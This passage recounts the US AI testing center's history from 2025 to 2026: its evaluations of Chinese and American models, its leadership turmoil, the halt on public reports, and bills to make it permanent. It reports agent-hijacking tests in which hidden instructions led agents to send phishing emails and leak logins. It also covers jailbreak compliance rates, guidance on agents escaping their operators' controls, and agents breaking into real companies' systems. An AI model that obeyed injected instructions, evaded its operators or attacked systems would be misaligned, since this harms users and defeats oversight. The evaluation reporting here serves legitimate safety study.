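On September 30, 2025, the center published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models: R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1. It compared them with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The center used 19 benchmarks, some public and some private ones it had built with universities and federal agencies, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

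The best American model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks.

The differences in security were much larger. One set of tests covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page to divert an AI agent from its user's task. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as agents based on American frontier models to follow such instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away login details. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

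In a March 2026 post, NIST recalled that the staff had already described improvements to their hijacking tests about a year earlier, before the renaming. This supports former Commerce official Jim Secreto's argument in February that a new administration would need the existing technical staff for its own policy.

The center also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did, and that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000 percent since January. Lutnick used the results to declare that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

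The center's staff were much more restrained than Lutnick. They wrote that including models did not "assert their superiority over any other model on any specific task or in general", and that their measurements had known limitations. MeriTalk reported these caveats but repeated Lutnick's version in its headline, *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*.

### Did the comparison serve trade policy?

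Eric Hartford, who develops AI models with few built-in restrictions, thought the report was meant to discourage people from using Chinese models. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he called it a "political hit piece" and industrial policy presented as security research. He had an interest in the matter because he builds and promotes open models, but several of his points can be checked.

He was right that the center had not announced finding a backdoor, and NIST's list of key findings does not mention any. This is only weak evidence that DeepSeek's models have no backdoors, given Fist's warning in April about how hard they are to detect. Hartford also pointed out a distinction missing from Lutnick's warning: sending data to DeepSeek's own service in China carries a different risk from running a downloaded copy, which need not send data to anyone.

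Hartford's complaint about the choice of models is weaker. He wanted other open models in the comparison, such as Meta's Llama, on the theory that open models in general have weaker safeguards. The center did include gpt-oss, an American model with public weights, though one such model is not enough to tell whether weak safeguards are typical. Hartford also objected to private benchmarks because outsiders cannot reproduce them. That is a real drawback, though UK AISI had accepted it in 2024 so that it could use questions that models had not already seen.

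The cost comparison was the easiest part to attack. NIST claimed in a heading that DeepSeek models cost more than "comparable U.S. models", but the 35 percent saving it reported below came from one American model. An article reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC identified that model as GPT-5-mini and explained that the center had compared what developers pay to use each model over the internet. DeepSeek had since cut its prices by more than half, and users could also run its models on their own machines. The administration's preferred conclusion about cost went beyond the evidence, and price matters much more to trade than to security.

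None of this explains a difference as large as 94 percent versus 8 percent. A company building a product on R1-0528 would want to know about that difference whatever the government's motives were. Trade policy had more influence on which models the center tested and how Lutnick presented the results than on the results themselves. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) accordingly covered the evaluation as part of a "tech war".

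### Kimi K2 Thinking

The center published its next evaluation, with less fanfare, on December 12. It tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, which had released the weights on November 6. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* does not quote Lutnick and describes the model as the most capable yet from a Chinese developer. The scores below are the percentage of tasks solved on six of the evaluation's eight capability benchmarks.

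| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (attacking known software flaws) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (practice break-ins) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| GPQA (advanced science questions) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 83.8 | 79.3 |
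| SMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 93.1 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 84.3 | 77.6 |

Kimi trailed the leading American models in cyber and software work but beat all of them on one mathematics test. The center published that result, which is evidence against the suspicion that it would report only Chinese failures. In its summary, though, the center slightly understated the results in its table, calling Kimi a "modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1. That description fits Cybench, where the two models tied, but not CVE-Bench, where Kimi scored almost 14 points higher.

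The censorship findings were also more detailed than a campaign against Chinese AI would have needed. Kimi agreed with about 26 percent of the Communist Party talking points in the test in Chinese but only 7 percent in English, and it censored little in Spanish and Arabic. The center did not exaggerate the model's popularity either. It reported that people had downloaded Kimi only a tenth as often as DeepSeek R1 a month after each model's release.

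The table also includes an American model, GPT-5, which solved 73.5 percent of Cybench's challenges. A year earlier, in the autumn of 2024, the best model in AISI's Sonnet test had solved 35 percent. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the settings may have differed, but they suggest a large increase in the ability to break into computer systems. A safety institute might have emphasized that increase, but the center used GPT-5 as a point of comparison for Kimi.

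### American models tested with UK AISI

The center tested American products in their own right in 2025, and the companies gave the fullest accounts. In September, shortly before the DeepSeek evaluation appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic each described their work with the center and UK AISI. OpenAI reported that the center's testers had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for its user on the web. The company said it fixed them within one business day. Anthropic said that both organizations had probed the safeguards on its Claude models, in some cases before release, and that it had strengthened them as a result.

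The work on ChatGPT Agent is the defenders' best evidence from this period because it made an American product safer, while the DeepSeek evaluation could only warn customers. It also showed that the 2024 agreements were still leading to tests, and that the tests led to repairs. The public summary of the 2024 Sonnet test had not recorded any repairs.

Critics could reply that the public learned of these flaws because OpenAI chose to describe them. Security testers normally keep a flaw private until the developer has fixed it, so the delay in disclosure does not suggest favoritism. But a company has much less reason to write about a flaw it failed to fix, and the center had no duty to disclose one. The published accounts may therefore leave out the less flattering findings.

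### Standards for agents and advice for federal buyers

In February 2026 the center turned to AI agents in general. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* set out three aims: for people to adopt agents with confidence, for agents to act securely on their users' behalf, and for agents to work smoothly with one another. For example, an agent that buys something for its user has to prove to the shop's software that it has permission.

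ANSI, which coordinates voluntary standards in the United States, described the initiative's three parts in *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The center would support industry-led standards and American leadership in international standards bodies, encourage openly developed protocols for agents, and research agents' security and identity. Guidelines and other results would follow in later months.

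Critics of the renaming had asked who would define the "standards" in the center's name, and under the first part of the initiative, industry would lead that work. NIST also planned listening sessions and formal requests for information, which let universities and public interest groups comment but not vote. NIST's page *AI Agent Standards Initiative* adds the aim of "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". Secure agents would also be useful to people who don't care about American dominance, and the DeepSeek tests had shown how badly a hijacked agent could behave.

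On March 18 the center signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing and shared services for federal agencies. The center would advise on testing models in USAi, a platform where federal employees try out and use AI. GSA expected help with benchmarks, both choosing and interpreting them, and with trials in real government work, as well as guidelines and checklists for other agencies. NIST's announcement, *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), linked the agreement to the Action Plan's call for agencies to evaluate AI for themselves.

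That announcement also brought back the word "pre-deployment", which Commerce had dropped in June, but now it meant testing a system before a federal agency began using it. By then, the public might have had it for months. Such tests protect the government as a customer and give developers that want federal contracts a reason to fix what the testers find, but they give no early warning of a dangerous new ability.

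### Whether the balance moved away from American developers

| Kind of work | Known output, July 2025 to March 2026 | What the public received |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of US frontier models | Security tests of OpenAI and Anthropic products, with UK AISI also taking part; GPT-5, Opus 4 and others as comparison models | The companies' accounts, and scores published alongside those of Chinese models |
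| Tests of foreign models | Evaluations of DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking | Scores on capability, security, censorship and adoption |
| Standards and procurement | The AI Agent Standards Initiative and the agreement with GSA | Announcements, with most of the guidance still to come |

Some research falls outside the table, such as the measurement practices that NIST published with its international partners.

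The center's published testing clearly shifted toward Chinese models. AISI's two main test reports of 2024 both covered American models before release. No comparable report from the center on an unreleased American model is known from these nine months, although American companies released several frontier models in that time. The two evaluations it published in detail were of Chinese models that were already available. This is close to what the critics' view implied, and close to what would have counted against the defenders' view.

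How the staff divided their work between American and Chinese models is much harder to judge. In a briefing for its January hearing on the plan, the House Science Committee (2026) wrote that the center tested "the most advanced American and foreign AI models", but it gave no numbers, and neither side could count tests that the center kept confidential. Publishing on Chinese models was also easier than publishing on unreleased American ones, which a developer may share only on condition of secrecy. The White House had asked for published work on Chinese models but not on American ones, so the public record would have tilted toward Chinese models even if the staff had divided their time equally.

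The shift still made it harder for outsiders to check the government's testing of American models. Under AISI, outsiders could read how the government had tested a new American model and what it had found. By March 2026 they had to rely mostly on the developer for that information. The center may have kept its ability to test American models, and the testing agreements of May 2026 suggest that developers thought it had.

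### Who changed their mind

Hardly any advocates publicly changed their positions. ARI still supported the center and opposed the administration on state laws, and Public Citizen still wanted binding rules. No statement has been found in which Carson, Oduro or Carvão revised their view of the renaming because of the DeepSeek or Kimi test results.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who had been undecided about the renaming, changed his view more than any other commentator. In July, he wrote in *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good* that the plan's specific proposals, though not the rhetoric around them, were far better than he had expected.

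Lutnick had not retracted anything either, but in June he had dismissed AI safety as a matter of opinion, which is hard to reconcile with his use of the word "dangerous" in September. He was now praising a report whose most striking figure came from a test of whether a model would refuse harmful requests. AISI had run the same kind of test on Claude in 2024.

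## Lost directors, halted reports and a second renaming, April to December 2026

Collin Burns became the center's director on Monday, April 20, 2026, and had left the job by Thursday. He was an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, two companies whose models the center tested. Unnamed sources told The Washington Post that the White House had forced him out because officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, according to Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026).

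Anthropic was then in a public fight with the administration. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security". *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported the Commerce Department's milder account. The department said it had decided to go in a different direction while Burns was still being onboarded, and had chosen Chris Fall instead.

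These accounts differ on who made the decision and why. The Post's is more specific, and Commerce gave no reason. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, which also relied on the Post, the White House acted after realizing where Burns had worked. If so, Commerce had hired him without making sure the White House would accept him, and it did not have the final say over who ran its own testing body.

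The removal probably made recruitment harder too. Few people have built frontier models, and most of them did so at a handful of companies. Paul Christiano, who still led the center's AI safety work, had come from OpenAI. A specialist considering a government job now had reason to worry about the administration's quarrels with a former employer.

Fall had a more conventional background for a senior official. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and earlier worked at the Office of Naval Research. Within two weeks of taking over, he announced the center's largest expansion of access to American models.

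### Three more developers and a missing web page

On May 5, the center announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently gave the center versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. Testers could then measure what a model could do without first getting around its refusals, which matters because a determined attacker might bypass them anyway. The agreements also supported testing in classified environments, one of OpenAI's March 2025 proposals.

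NIST also gave a count of the center's work for the first time since the renaming, saying it had completed "more than 40 such evaluations", some of them on leading models that developers had not yet released. NIST was referring to evaluations under the agreements with developers, so most or all were probably of American models. This weakens the suspicion that the center had turned almost entirely to Chinese ones.

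But the figure is hard to interpret. NIST did not separate tests done before a model's release from those done after, and "to date" may include AISI's work in 2024. It also did not say what counted as an evaluation, which could be several weeks of work by a team or a short check of one safeguard. The government had published detailed reports on only a few of these tests.

Less than a week later, the announcement disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported on May 11 that the link led to an error message and later redirected to the center's own site. Commerce did not explain the change, which could have been a clumsy reorganization or a sign that someone disliked the publicity. The removal did not end the agreements, and NIST's version of the announcement is still online.

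NIST also renamed its AI Safety Consortium the Artificial Intelligence Consortium that month, according to The National. The consortium was a group of outside organizations that had helped AISI with guidelines. NIST said the group would now focus on innovation and adoption, continue some of its earlier work and accept new members.

### The June order and the halt to public reports

President Trump signed an executive order on June 2 that gave other agencies a large role in testing AI. The order allowed companies to voluntarily give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft had reportedly allowed 90 days. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) summarizes the order as a call for rapid work on cybersecurity standards and evaluation, along with stronger defenses for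 government networks.

Trump assigned the central task to the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They were to create a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models and set the threshold at which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Under the center's agreements, by contrast, testing was partly meant to give the developer feedback.

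A week later, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the center to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarized the Journal's story. The center would keep testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials thought the order had given a new group work that the center was already doing.

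Officials had a plausible reason for secrecy. A detailed report on how a model broke into a computer system could help attackers, and concern was growing that Anthropic's Mythos and similar models could assist with cyberattacks or biological weapons. But the government could have withheld the dangerous details and published the rest, as UK AISI did in 2024 when it kept its biology findings out of the joint report on Claude. A general pause prevented the center from publishing even results that were useless to attackers, such as how often a model refused harmful requests.

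The halt also changed less than it might seem, because the center's detailed public evaluations since the first renaming had mostly covered Chinese models. The June instruction mainly removed the possibility that the center would resume regular reports on new American models.

OpenAI had called for a stronger center only the week before. The clearest protest from Congress came from Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, who wrote on June 30 to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office. He asked them to let the center publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers build on the work and businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He also wanted the NSA and the center to work together. His office sent copies to the Treasury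 and Commerce secretaries, the NSA's director and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

Budd argued for openness on the grounds of competition with China, as defenders of the institute had done in early 2025. He did not appeal to AI safety or accuse the administration of hiding bad news. That made it easier for a Republican to object, but it was a stronger argument for reports on Chinese models than for reports on American ones.

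The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), published on June 16, was much more hostile. The center, a legal institute that often criticizes executive power, argued that cuts to agencies, contradictory policies and openness to outside interests had undermined trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI.

### The decisions on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

Because of Mythos' hacking ability, Anthropic at first gave only about 40 organizations access to it, then released a public version with more safeguards in June. On the night of June 12, the government imposed export controls so strict that Anthropic took its most advanced models offline entirely, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The White House said it had first threatened controls after learning that Anthropic had given access to Mythos to a foreign organization with direct ties to the Chinese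 Communist Party. One person familiar with the administration's thinking also complained that Anthropic had failed to communicate with it.

The controls covered Mythos and Fable 5. They lasted nearly three weeks, until Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted them and said the company had addressed the government's safety concerns, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

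The center existed to understand models like these, and its parent department formally made the decision to block them, but the center played only a peripheral part in that decision. Transformer's July overview, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, described the decision as the result of a struggle for influence among people close to the president. Fall had reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical abilities, and his office seems to have tested it days before it went offline. He was not among the seven officials Politico named as participants in the White House's first discussions of Mythos, but he later held technical meetings with Anthropic and the administration.

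Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Wiles had more influence, and they pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Wiles did not usually handle AI policy day to day, but that Bessent had persuaded her to take seriously what Mythos could do to the financial sector. Cairncross was holding his own technical meetings and had clashed with Bessent.

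Although the center played a small role, its tests may have been sound and officials may have given them some weight. Part of the dispute was over who should have access to Mythos and whether the government could trust Anthropic, which no benchmark could settle. But the danger of a foreign rival getting the model depended on the model's capabilities, which the center was well placed to measure. When Lutnick said the company had met the government's concerns, the public could not tell whether the center's testers had reached the same conclusion.

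OpenAI's experience was similar. Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* reported that the White House asked the company to restrict its next model to government-approved users. The administration delayed and then approved GPT-5.6, and Transformer again found that the center played only a peripheral role. In the documentation published with these models, OpenAI and Anthropic credit UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities but credit the center with none. Companies choose what to include in these documents, and classified findings would not appear, so the omission is suggestive evidence at best.

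The government had now shown that it could delay or restrict a release, but it did so through export controls and pressure from the White House. The testers, who had the technical knowledge, still had no formal power over the outcome, and the officials who did could reject their advice without explaining why.

### A Chinese model and another departure

The halt on reports was incomplete. On July 17, the center published its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai with publicly available weights. It had finished the work nine days earlier. According to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model was probably the most capable with public weights when Z.ai released it in June. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier.

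On cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 performed similarly to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was released only about four months earlier. In September 2025, cyber had been one of the areas with the widest gap between American models and DeepSeek's. The center also found that GLM-5.2 would help develop cyberattacks and refused fewer sensitive biology questions than American models. But the model appeared to resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than other Chinese models the center had tested, and the center listed this among its main findings. The center also warned that anyone running such a model on their own machines could get around its safeguards, however well they performed in the tests.

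This assessment may have come out during the pause because officials meant to stop only reports on American models. They may instead have made an exception because the administration wanted attention on Chinese models, or relaxed the rule after Budd's letter. No official is known to have explained it. Whatever the reason, allowing a report on a Chinese model while keeping the center's tests of American ones private would fit what critics had expected of the center since 2025.

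NDTV complained that the center had revealed little about how it evaluated models. The complaint was fair for the center's private work but less fair for GLM-5.2, because the full assessment of that model has appendices on the tests and methods.

Three days after the assessment appeared, Commerce confirmed that Fall was resigning after three months as director. Arvind Raman, the new head of NIST and a former engineering dean at Purdue University, also became the center's acting director. A Commerce official told Axios that the department had always intended Fall's appointment to be temporary and that Raman was already reviewing candidates. The department expected to name a new director within weeks.

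The statement Commerce gave Mitchell in April had introduced Fall as "the next Director" and praised his scientific leadership, without mentioning a temporary appointment. Commerce may have planned a short term without saying so, or it may have wanted his departure to look less abrupt. The department gave no reason for his resignation, so there is little basis for treating it as a protest over the halted reports.

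Raman's double role had some advantages, since NIST's director outranks the head of a small center and can argue for it inside the department. But Raman also had to run NIST, and the center needed someone who could devote all their time to its disputes with other offices. That month, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a program to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across the government. NDTV noted that the White House named the Commerce Department, but not the center, among the participants.

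### An unpublished framework and questions from Congress

The administration finished its framework for voluntary cyber tests by August 1, the deadline in the June order. The tests were meant to show, before wide release, whether the most advanced American models could carry out cyberattacks. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the framework came weeks after AI agents had broken into real companies' systems.

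Outsiders could not read the framework. The White House would not comment on whether it planned to publish it, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before officials briefed them. A company that missed the briefing could find it hard to decide whether to take part. People outside the government also could not tell which agency would run each test, or what would happen if a model did badly.

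The center still had a role in this work. Semafor expected the framework to resemble evaluations already under way, and Transformer had noted reports that the center would have a "crucial" part in the administration's voluntary standards. That would let the center's technical staff keep using the methods they had developed, but the NSA's director would decide who could see the results.

On August 13, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House China Committee, sent Lutnick questions about the center. Khanna (2026) wrote that it had been unable to keep the stable leadership it needed. He also asked why it had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation’s (CAISI) Lack*, 2026).

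The evaluations of DeepSeek and Kimi both covered censorship, but the main findings on GLM-5.2 do not include it. The omission was odd, because a study of censorship in Chinese models was the only testing work that the AI Action Plan had specifically asked the center to publish. Khanna linked the gap to the lack of a director. If GLM-5.2 is an example of that gap, the vacancy can't be the whole explanation, because Fall was still in office when the assessment came out.

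Khanna and Budd both cited China in arguing that the center should publish more. Neither asked in these letters for reports on particular American models. Their complaints show that the center still had supporters in both parties, but they were defending the part of its work that least needed companies' cooperation.

### The change to "super intelligence"

The center's second renaming followed a change in federal terminology and had much less to do with the center itself. In September, Trump began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and an executive order then directed agencies to use that term, or "SI", in official communications and documents other than statutes, according to ExecutiveGov. A NIST topic page first published in 2017 is titled *Super intelligence* and was last modified on September 30. By October 12, news outlets were calling the center the Center for Advancing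 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Lutnick had presented the 2025 name change as a break with the institute's past. This time, officials changed terminology across the executive branch. The NSA now had a Super Intelligence Security Center, and NIST's consortium became the SI Consortium. NIST kept the center's six assignments almost word for word, so the new name is weak evidence that its work changed. None of the groups that argued over the first renaming is known to have published a statement on this one.

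Some people outside the government adopted the term "super intelligence." On November 2, Hammond's *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* explained why the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, was renaming its AI program. He defined super intelligence as persistent agents that pursue goals and outperform human experts in several respects, and "AI" as a much broader category that includes spam filters. The administration used the two terms interchangeably, so Hammond's definition does not describe what the center was supposed to test.

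A new body that Trump announced on October 4 mattered more to the center's position. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead it, along with officials from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. It would report directly to Trump and Wiles. Its duties included coordinating the government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure providers and public interest groups. That overlapped with the center's role as industry's main contact in the government, and nobody from the center was among the named leaders.

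### What still appeared in October

In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA jointly published voluntary guidance on what to do when AI agents escape their operators' controls during training or testing.

Scale AI also released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it had developed with the center. Its 600 questions cover subjects such as molecular design and chemical synthesis. Many involve work with both harmless and dangerous uses, since the steps for making a useful substance can resemble those for making a harmful one. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* described the aim as measuring how much a model would help a user with such work and where its safeguards fell short.

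Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67 percent. The models often disagreed with experts about how dangerous a question was, and they usually answered even when they had recognized a possible harmful use. Contrary to the Scale researchers' expectations, refusals did not become more common as the risk rose and the benefit fell.

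The center could still do original work on one of the dangers in its remit, but the benchmark had taken some 20 months since Scale and the institute announced their partnership in February 2025. The government chose chemistry as the subject, while the company tested the models and described the findings to the press. Scale sells testing services and said it could easily build similar tests in other areas, so it had a commercial reason to promote the partnership. Still, keeping the questions private would help prevent developers from training models on them.

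| Kind of work | What is known to have appeared after the June halt | Who published it |
|---|---|---|
| The center's reports on individual American models | None | No publisher |
| The center's assessments of Chinese models | GLM-5.2, in July | NIST |
| Benchmarks developed with a company | DualChem, with results from about 30 frontier models | Scale AI |
| Guidance for developers | Practices for handling incidents during training and testing | NIST, the NSA and CISA |

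### Closer to the White House

In October, the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* summarized the story, which cited an unnamed White House official as saying that problems coordinating with Commerce had shown the need to bring the center's leaders closer to decisions on AI. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the center.

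If that is accurate, the White House helped run the center from about April, the month Burns lost his job. That would help explain how Cairncross could tell a Commerce office in June to stop publishing.

The Associated Press gave a somewhat different account on November 8. In *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), two former government officials said the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two sources knew about the continuing discussions and asked for anonymity to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

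The Associated Press's claim about informal reporting therefore rests on two unnamed people who no longer worked for the government. The Information's story, which cited current officials and described a similar shift, makes the claim more believable. But the two outlets may have been describing different stages of one plan or separate arrangements, and neither published a document showing who would answer to whom.

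Critics told the Associated Press that the arrangement could make testing political, and that White House officials might alter or soften findings on questions as serious as cybersecurity and biological weapons to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists hoped that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts could make policy in the public interest. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, objected that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that required secrecy, at the expense of privacy, civil rights and consumer protection. Oduro had raised a similar concern about the center's remit in 2025.

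Others thought the center might gain prominence and perhaps money from being closer to Trump. The events of June partly support this view. The center had tested a model central to a national dispute but had little influence over the result, partly because the decisive discussions took place at the White House. A tester who could speak to Kratsios or Wiles before a decision might do more good than one who sent a careful report to Commerce and got no reply.

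Kratsios and Cairncross, who would supervise the officials, had different records on the center. Kratsios told lawmakers that it would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, so he might help it get them. Cairncross had helped stop its public reports. The center could therefore gain money and influence but lose what remained of its freedom to publish.

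An informal arrangement is also harder to check than a formal transfer. If the law required the center's director to advise the president, Congress could ask what advice he had given and whether officials had acted on it. An unwritten request to keep a White House office informed might leave no record of who had asked to change a test or delay its results. The halt on publication had already happened, but neither news account reports that anyone altered a finding, so the danger to the center's scientific judgment remained a possibility.

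Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group that works on technology, asked what role government testing would play if companies also set up their own evaluations or hired outsiders to do them. In September, leading AI companies had agreed in a voluntary pact to use independent auditors. One answer is that a government tester can use classified intelligence and is not paid by the developer. However, the center still depended on developers for access, and it could no longer freely show the public what it had learned.

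Commerce is not known to have named a permanent director by December 5, although in July it had expected to do so within weeks. There is also no known announcement that the center would resume regular public assessments.

### Whether the defenders became critics

No group that welcomed the center in June 2025 is known to have withdrawn its support. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the trade associations are not known to have called the renaming a mistake. Some of the center's supporters became more critical of how the administration treated it. Budd, the clearest example, had praised the center's work and now wanted officials to stop withholding that work from the public.

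In a June 2025 memo, a fellow at the Federation of American Scientists had proposed that the center's director advise the president. The fellow had also proposed outside reviews of the center's work, which would have offered some protection against the political pressure that Siegel Singh feared. The informal arrangement described by the Associated Press had no such protection, so the federation had not necessarily reversed itself on White House influence.

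Transformer had concluded in June 2025 that the center would do much the same work as before. In July 2026, two people familiar with the center told Transformer that the testing and research had continued. But Transformer now wrote that the center had been "sidelined". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who had welcomed the Action Plan's proposals on evaluations, told Transformer he wanted the center to be able to do more of what UK AISI did.

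These views fit Carson's claim that the institute's "core mission" had survived, if he meant the tests themselves, but they fit much less well with the hope that a remit Republicans liked would protect the people running those tests. Burns had lost his job over a connection to a company, and the White House had stopped the center's reports even though a Republican senator valued them.

The critics had predicted political control more accurately, but many of them had also said the 2025 change meant the government was giving up on AI safety. By late 2026, the administration was restricting the release of American models and arranging for several agencies to test them in secret. It had taken a strong interest in some of the dangers of advanced AI and wanted to decide who would hear about them.

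## Attempts to fund the center, write it into law or build testing elsewhere

By the summer of 2026, the White House had removed one of the center's directors and stopped its public reports, but no official is known to have proposed abolishing it. Advocates had been asking Congress since 2024 to write the institute into law, mainly because a Commerce Secretary could otherwise close it without asking Congress. The resulting bills offered much better protection against closure than against a White House that wanted to keep the center and control it.

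### Two bills to make the center permanent

The Senate Commerce Committee approved a version of the older proposal, the Future of AI Innovation Act, by voice vote in 2024. Democrats Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper and Republicans Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn reintroduced it on February 26, 2026, according to MeriTalk. The bill would establish the center in law and require NIST to build teams that attack AI systems to find weaknesses and teams that defend them. NIST would also work on detecting and labeling AI-generated content, which the Commerce Department dropped from the center's assignments in 2025. Much of the bill has little to do with testing, including prize competitions, at least 20 public datasets, a coalition with allies on standards, and a review of federal rules that may hold back innovation.

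That breadth probably helped the bill attract support. Its backers included both advocates, such as Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), and trade associations, such as the software association SIIA, as in 2024, when 50 groups asked senators to authorize AISI. A safety advocate could support the bill for the testing, and a software company could support it for the datasets and voluntary standards. The full Senate is not known to have voted on it, and MeriTalk's account of the bill gives no annual budget for the center.

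The House bill is narrower. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on June 18, 2026, and AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists seven co-sponsors, two of them Democrats. The House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0 a week later.

As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would require the center's director to evaluate American and foreign frontier systems and to set up a process for voluntary agreements with developers. Those agreements would allow classified and unclassified tests covering cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The House Science Committee reports that it then added several tasks by voice vote, including standards for AI agents, research on interpretability and an assessment of trends in AI systems that carry out AI research on their own. The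 last two cover some of the concerns about loss of control that critics had found missing from the 2025 remit.

No advocacy group's formal position on this bill has been found. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Transformer that the center could do much the same work as it was already doing, "but maybe a little bit better". The bill would also rename the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Obernolte wrote it before the center's name changed to include "super intelligence", so if Congress passed it as written, the center would get its fourth name in about three years.

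### What a statute would have changed in 2026

Transformer expected that writing the center into law would help "insulate it from political influence". The House bill would give it narrower protection by requiring the Commerce Secretary to maintain a center inside NIST, so closing it would take another act of Congress until the law expired after five years. The Secretary would also have to report annually to two congressional committees on the center's budget, goals and staff shortages, some of which Representative Khanna had to ask about by letter in August.

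The bill would have partly addressed the center's small role in the dispute over Anthropic's Mythos. It would have required the White House to include the center's director in any interagency process it convened on AI policy, and it would have let the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council. But people close to the president had settled much of the Mythos dispute informally, and a seat in an official process would not have given the director a right to join those conversations.

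Collin Burns could have lost his job just as quickly under this bill. The Secretary would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term and could be dismissed without cause. The Secretary would have to appoint a director within three months of enactment but would have no deadline for filling a later vacancy.

The bill says the director "may" release an evaluation, "as the Director determines appropriate". This would at least make publication the director's decision by law, and the National Cyber Director would have had a weaker basis for ordering a pause. But a director could still be fired for publishing against the White House's wishes, and the bill would not require the director to publish anything.

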